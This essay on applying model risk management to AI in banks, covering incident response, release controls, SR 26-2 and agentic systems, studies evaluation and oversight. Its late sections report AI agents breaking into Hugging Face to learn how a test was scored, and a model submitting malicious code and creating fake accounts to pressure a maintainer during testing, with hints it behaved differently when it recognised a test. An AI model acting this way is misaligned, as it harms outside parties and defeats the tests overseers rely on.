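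In the preparation phase, the lender defines what counts as an incident, assigns roles and sets aside a budget. *AI IR Checklist Preparation* (2020) also includes a "kill switch" and offline backups of models. Hall and his co-authors suggest that staff talk through a realistic incident. Staff should be able to say who can take the model offline, what that would cost and which regulators they would have to call.

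Identification starts when staff find the income error through the index or a complaint, and ends when they have told management and the response team. To contain the incident, the lender stops the automatic refusals. *AI IR Checklist Containment* (2020) lists whom to inform where appropriate, including regulators, customers and public incident databases. In *For When Artificial Intelligence Goes Awry*, Heires (2020) quotes Hall as saying that risk and compliance staff have a strong role at this stage because they know which regulations the company may have broken.

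Eradication means repairing or replacing whatever is causing the harm. If the lender can't stop lending, *AI IR Checklist Eradication* (2020) suggests temporary replacements such as business rules, human case workers or an earlier model that the company trusts. Staff should test the replacement too. If the lender gets 2,000 applications a day and a case worker can handle 20, it needs 100 case workers, so it would have to arrange for them, or prepare a set of simple rules, long before the incident.

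In recovery, staff correct the form, check that the model performs as well as it did before and add a control against similar errors. The lender should also reconsider the applicants it wrongly refused. Afterwards, the team revises its plan based on what went wrong.

Incident response also tests the other controls, because staff need a saved copy to restore an earlier model and a record of normal performance to tell whether the system has recovered. Much of the case for these plans rests on experience in computer security, and Hall's firm sold such services. But other organisations have taken up the approach. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026), an industry framework, describes a similar process in four phases.

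Hall and his co-authors also want customers to be able to appeal a decision and staff to be able to override it. SR 11-7 treated overrides as evidence about a model's quality, while Hall also treats them as a remedy for the person affected. An applicant who sees an incorrect income of $5,000 on a refusal notice can report the error on the first day, before the monthly index moves. An appeal works only if the person who hears it can change the result, rather than just run the same figures through the same model again. Many people who were wrongly refused will go to another lender instead of appealing, so a low number of appeals is weak evidence that few refusals were wrong.

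The chapter recommends separating the technical permissions for developing and releasing a system. Data scientists control their own development environment, but a product manager, tester, lawyer or executive has to release the finished system. Developers without release permission can't release a model, so the control doesn't rely on them obeying a written rule. It fails if the approver approves a release without checking it or shares a password. It can also delay an urgent repair, so the lender needs a fast route for emergencies, with a review afterwards.

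Hall also suggests writing important code twice, either with two people working separately or with one person using two programming languages, and then resolving any differences. A second version might well have exposed the faulty formula in JPMorgan's risk model. Writing the code twice won't help if the instructions are wrong, because both versions will contain the same mistake.

Bug bounties pay people outside the development team to find problems. Security companies use them to find software flaws, and Hall and his co-authors would extend them to problems with safety, privacy and reliability. An outsider paid for each fault has a better incentive to find them than a validator whose colleagues want to hear that everything is fine. Outsiders would struggle to test a credit model, though, because they can't see the loan records and shouldn't submit false applications. The chapter's alternative,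 a contest among the company's own teams, would suit a lender better.

### The version for small organisations

These controls are expensive, and Hall and his co-authors accept that only large organisations can apply them all. Regulators have since replaced SR 11-7, and the FDIC's *Agencies Issue Revised Model Risk Guidance* (2026) also says that a bank should tailor its model risk management to its size, complexity and model risk.

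The chapter reduces validation and audit to three tasks that nearly any organisation can manage. Someone who didn't build the system tests it, someone checks the company's legal and other obligations, and someone approves important releases. For organisations that can't adopt MRM in full, Hall and his co-authors also recommend an incident response plan as a cheap and effective control. Datasheets and model cards, which are short standard forms, can replace the long documents.

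This minimum is sensible because a colleague with two free days could find the collections variable in the credit model, and a one-page plan with the right phone numbers is much better than none. But in a company of twelve people, the tester probably reports to the same boss as the developer and may soon need the developer's help. Under SR 11-7, a tester needed competence, incentives and influence, and a small company may be able to supply only competence. It also has no third line of defence, so nobody checks whether the tester did the job.

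The minimum also takes more work than it appears to. An incident plan is of little use until someone notices an incident, so the company has to keep monitoring its systems after release. With only the three-part review, the lender could have approved a sound credit model and then refused good borrowers for months because of the new app.

A small company can still pose a large risk. Ten people can sell a tenant-screening model to thousands of landlords, and an error in it could keep many families out of a home. Such a company has only enough staff for the minimum process. But by Hall's reasoning, the amount of review should depend on the model's materiality, which here calls for the full process. The company would therefore have to pay for independent validators or stay out of that market until it could.

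## Whether the template fits generative AI and agents

A tenant-screening model produces a score that someone can later compare with what the tenant did, whereas a chatbot writes paragraphs and an agent may send a payment or change a file. US regulators left generative AI and agents out when they rewrote the banks' guidance in April 2026, so the practice Hall recommends no longer officially covers these systems, even in banks.

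### What SR 26-2 keeps and changes

The three agencies have kept the core of SR 11-7 and still describe effective challenge, validation, monitoring, outcomes analysis and a model inventory as good practice. Their guidance still covers conventional machine learning, including the credit models that Hall often wrote about.

Much of the rest of the guidance is looser, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell calls the change a shift toward flexibility. The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets, although a smaller bank with many complex models may need it too. A model must now be a "complex" quantitative method, which excludes simple arithmetic in a spreadsheet and software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. JPMorgan's value-at-risk model would still count, because its spreadsheets applied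 a statistical theory. The timing of reviews now depends on the model, and a bank that urgently needs a model may use it under extra controls before validators have finished. Supervisors won't criticise a bank just for departing from the guidance, but they can still act if it manages its models so badly that it breaks the law or operates unsafely.

The wording on independence has changed too. In 2011 the agencies suggested separate reporting lines for validators, though they judged independence by results. In 2026 they asked for "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" and wrote that good validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". Hall wants more structure than the agencies proposed in either year, with a chief model risk officer who reports to the board.

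JPMorgan's separate review group failed in the London Whale case, so having such a group doesn't guarantee rigorous review. But reviewers who lack independence will struggle to be rigorous.

The exclusion is in a footnote. The agencies call generative and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving" and therefore outside the guidance. They add that a bank's existing risk management "should guide the determination of appropriate governance and controls" for anything the guidance doesn't cover, so a bank still has to govern its chatbot but has to work out how to do it.

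### What regulators did next

In the bulletin announcing SR 26-2, the OCC (2026) wrote that the agencies would "in the near future" issue a request for information, a formal call for public comment, on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. A briefing by the consultancy CRA, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), still described this as a plan in July. The agencies do not appear to have issued the request since.

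Examiners got help sooner, in September, when the umbrella group for state regulators published questions and risk tiers for examining AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The group's members supervise about 79 per cent of US banks. A month later, Anand, Seers and Wilkes (2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*) reported that federal regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems.

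On November 4, the OCC released *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title is a new official term for AI in general, taken from an executive order, but the framework mainly concerns generative and agentic systems. The OCC suggests that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, even when the technology is simple. A rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

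According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), examiners may find some MRM principles instructive for these systems. But a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work, for instance if a vendor keeps updating the model. The framework sets no requirements for banks. US regulators excluded generative AI from the guidance in April, and in November the OCC applied part of the guidance to it again as suggestions.

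### The case for extending MRM

*Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, describes a March 2026 proposal by Krishan Kumar Sharma, who leads model risk work at Citi. Sharma wants banks to classify both a generative system and each application built on it as models, and to validate them before release. He also wants people to check the output and staff to choose prompts from an approved library. Sharma says the proposal is based on real tests, but he kept the results confidential, so outsiders can't judge how well it works.

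While SR 11-7 was still in force, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs validated generative tools by default, including assistants such as Microsoft's Copilot. Most banks called Copilot a productivity tool and did not validate it.

Much of MRM doesn't require a formula to inspect. A bank can write down what a tool is for, list who uses it, have an independent person try to break it, and forbid uses where it fails. It doesn't have to validate everything the underlying model can do. If the bank uses a language model to sort complaints into ten categories, validators can take 1,000 complaints that experienced staff have already sorted and count how often the tool agrees.

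The productivity label, by contrast, makes misuse easy. Staff who have an assistant for drafting emails can also ask it to summarise a loan file. If a loan officer relies on the summary, an assistant that no validator has reviewed is influencing credit decisions.

### The case that the gap is too wide

Paul Merrison, of the software company Tetrate, welcomed the exclusion in *SR 11-7 Just Wrote Itself Out of the GenAI Conversation* (2026), a post for FINOS, a foundation that promotes open-source software in finance. He thinks the 2011 guidance suited systems whose logic fits in a few equations. A generative application's behavior also depends on the wording of its prompt, the documents it retrieves, the tools it can use and the updates its vendor makes without notice. He still thinks such systems need validation, but he would rather regulators design something new than extend the old guidance.

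A former chief regulator argues in Risk.net's *When AI models malfunction, address the problem not the math* that governance of large language models should focus on outcomes that people can act on, rather than on interpreting the model. If a value-at-risk model fails a back-test, staff can trace the fault to a component, such as an out-of-date data series, and repair it. They can't do this with a large language model. An AI head at a large global bank told Risk.net, "You cannot validate a foundation model," meaning a general-purpose model on which others build applications.

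Connecting agents creates problems beyond those of each agent alone. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, describes processes in which one agent's output becomes the next one's input, so that errors spread and no named person answers for the result. If ten agents each do their step correctly 98 per cent of the time, the whole chain gets the right result only 82 per cent of the time. This assumes that the errors are independent and that nothing downstream corrects them. A bank that validated each agent separately could approve all ten and still have an unreliable process.

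This departs less from MRM than the article suggests. In 2011 the agencies already wanted banks to consider how models depend on one another, and SR 26-2 keeps that advice. Sharma concedes that foundation models are hard to validate in the traditional sense. The practical disagreement is about whether a bank should hold back a useful tool until validators have approved it.

### Hall's view, as of 2023 and 2024

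Hall's known statements on generative AI date from 2023 and 2024, and he is not known to have commented publicly on SR 26-2. In 2023 he told Fiddler that people working on generative AI often said "red teaming" when they meant validation. In computer security, a red team is a separate group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Hall didn't mind the term as long as the testing was thorough, adversarial and objective.

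In *Risk Management for LLMs*, a talk from about November 2023, Hall warned that someone typing tricky questions into a chatbot can't produce enough data to find rare failures. If a system gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 10,000, a tester who tries 200 prompts has a 2 per cent chance of seeing it. With 30,000 prompts the chance is 95 per cent, which is why Hall suggested using one language model to generate random prompts for another. This works only if the prompts resemble what users will type and there is a way to recognise dangerous answers. Hall also recommended benchmarks, checks on suppliers, limits on the length of chats and a way to switch the system off, noting that the person with authority to do so may be on a different continent from the person who knows how.

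Hall rejected the claim that risk-based governance can't handle generative AI. If every planned use is risky and of little value, he said, the organisation should reconsider the uses. He tried not to use generative systems for decisions, because they are designed to produce content and other kinds of AI are better suited to deciding. This keeps the systems that are hardest to validate away from the decisions where validation matters most. For example, a lender can make credit decisions with a model that it can back-test and use a chatbot to draft the letters to applicants.

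The rule is much harder to follow with agents, because an agent that issues a refund has already decided to grant it. Hall's reasons for the rule have also weakened. He dismissed decision-making "by guessing the next word" and told Fiddler that AI was nowhere near as smart as people. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, found with the company's language model, Claude. A system that produces text word by word can evidently reason very well. But a computer could check every step of that proof, and nobody can check a refused loan application in the same way, so Hall's caution about decisions may still be justified even if his low opinion of the technology is not.

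In the same talk, Hall said that paying him to manage risks such as AI systems acquiring resources, copying themselves or avoiding shutdown would be a waste of money. He was speaking about the systems of 2023. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. The agents weren't trying to avoid shutdown, but companies that run agents can no longer assume they will stay within the access they were given.

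### Models that the bank cannot see

A bank that rents a language model usually can't inspect its code or training data. Banks had the same problem with vendors' models long before language models. In SR 26-2, the agencies still expect a bank to understand a vendor model's design and development data, but accept that the vendor may withhold some of this information. They also accept that, for some models, comparison with another model may be more practical than examining the underlying theory.

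Updates make matters worse, but a bank can at least test for their effects. Suppose the complaint-sorting tool agrees with staff on 96 per cent of 1,000 test cases, and on 93 per cent of a similar set after an update. The margin of error on the difference, at the 95 per cent level, is about 2 points, so the drop is probably real. With 100 cases the margin would be over 6 points, and the bank could easily miss the change. The test won't show why the tool got worse, but the bank can go back to the earlier version if its contract allows, or stop using the tool for complaints.

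Testing a model's performance alone is a weaker check than also examining its design, because tests cover only the cases validators thought to try. To measure the difference, researchers could plant known faults in several models and compare what validators find with and without access to the models' internals. If validators without access catch nearly all the serious faults, their lack of access is a manageable problem.

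Many banks also depend on the same few vendors. Sharma (2026) warns in *SR 11-7 in the Age of Agentic AI* that this can cause failures at several institutions at once, which no bank's own validators can prevent. US regulators are revising their general guidance on suppliers and extended the public comment period in November, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

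### Scoring open-ended text

A generative model may answer the same question differently each time, as critics often point out, but this alone doesn't rule out back-testing. A credit model can't identify which borrower will default either, and validators test it over many loans. They can likewise ask a chatbot the same question 100 times and count the wrong answers.

The harder problem is deciding what counts as wrong. Validators can check a credit model's prediction against whether the borrower repaid, but no later event shows whether a summary of a loan file left out something important. Hall suggested avoiding the problem where possible by testing the result of the whole process, if the generative step feeds one that ends in a yes, a no or a number. This doesn't help with a general assistant, which people use for many different tasks.

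The text then needs grading, and at scale the grader will often be another model. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are seriously wrong. A grader that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the good ones will flag 585 answers, of which only 90 are bad. A validator who treats every flag as an error will put the error rate at almost six times its true level. The grader therefore needs validation too, against a sample that experts have marked by hand. If experts working separately can't agree on how to mark the sample, no score will be reliable. If they do agree, and their scores predict later complaints and corrections, outcomes analysis can work for text much as it does for loans.

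### Systems that change and act

Sharma also argues that periodic validation suits models that stay the same between reviews, but that a system that adapts as it runs can change a great deal without anyone formally redeveloping it. He would add continuous monitoring. This may be enough for a system that only gives advice, because a person can still ignore a bad answer.

An agent may do damage before anyone looks at a monitoring report. The OCC's framework therefore distinguishes a person who approves each action beforehand from one who watches and can step in. Approval is safer but slow, and people who approve hundreds of actions a day may stop reading them. A bank can also limit what the agent can do. If the payment system caps an agent's transfers at $10,000 a day, the bank knows the most it can lose through them each day without predicting the agent's behaviour.

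Permissions of this kind fit awkwardly into MRM, which starts by determining whether something is a model. The OCC's rule-based payment agent, a simple program with no statistical theory behind it, isn't a model under SR 26-2, yet it could do more harm than many systems that are. An inventory of everything that can act without approval would include it. Banks could compare losses and near misses under frequent validation with those under tight permissions if they agreed to share the records.

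### When the test does harm

Validators can test a credit model on old loan records without making new loans, but testing an agent realistically may require giving it real tools. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. During the test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), internet access was on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards were off.

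The institute later replayed the scenario. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person. Yet when asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful, so a validator who only interviewed it would have been misled. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested.

Applying this to model risk management is an inference. Back-testing assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use, which is true of a credit formula. If an agent behaves better when it recognises a test, a good result may be weak evidence of how it will behave in use. But the newer models may simply be safer. To tell which explanation is right, testers would need to compare how often a model misbehaves when it mentions being tested and when it doesn't, and check both rates against records of its real work.

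The evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents joined the Hugging Face break-in, and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. Effective challenge protects validators from pressure by colleagues, but a validator of agents also has to keep the test, the scoring and the records out of the agents' reach.

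### Harm to people outside the bank

Hugging Face was not part of OpenAI's evaluation, and the software maintainer had not agreed to be part of the institute's. MRM gives such third parties little direct protection. The agencies define model risk in SR 26-2 as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and their examples are again all harms to the bank.

Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance each year of a failure that would cost the bank $1 million and strangers $50 million. The bank's expected loss is $10,000 a year, while the total is $510,000. Paying $100,000 a year for a control that prevents the failure would lose the bank money, even though the bank and strangers together would be $410,000 a year better off on average. Hall's version of materiality can include the harm to strangers, so in principle it would justify the control. But the bank has little financial reason to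 use Hall's version unless it has to pay for that harm.

Merrison points out that fair-lending and credit-reporting rules still apply to generative AI after the exclusion, but these protect applicants and customers, not a company that a bank's agent attacks. The American Banker article says that courts are placing liability on the organisations that deploy AI, while vendors cap what they will pay and insurers may exclude generative AI from standard policies. If so, more of the $50 million would fall on the bank, and even a purely self-interested bank would buy the control. Incident reports would show how often this happens if they recorded who suffered each loss and who eventually paid for it.
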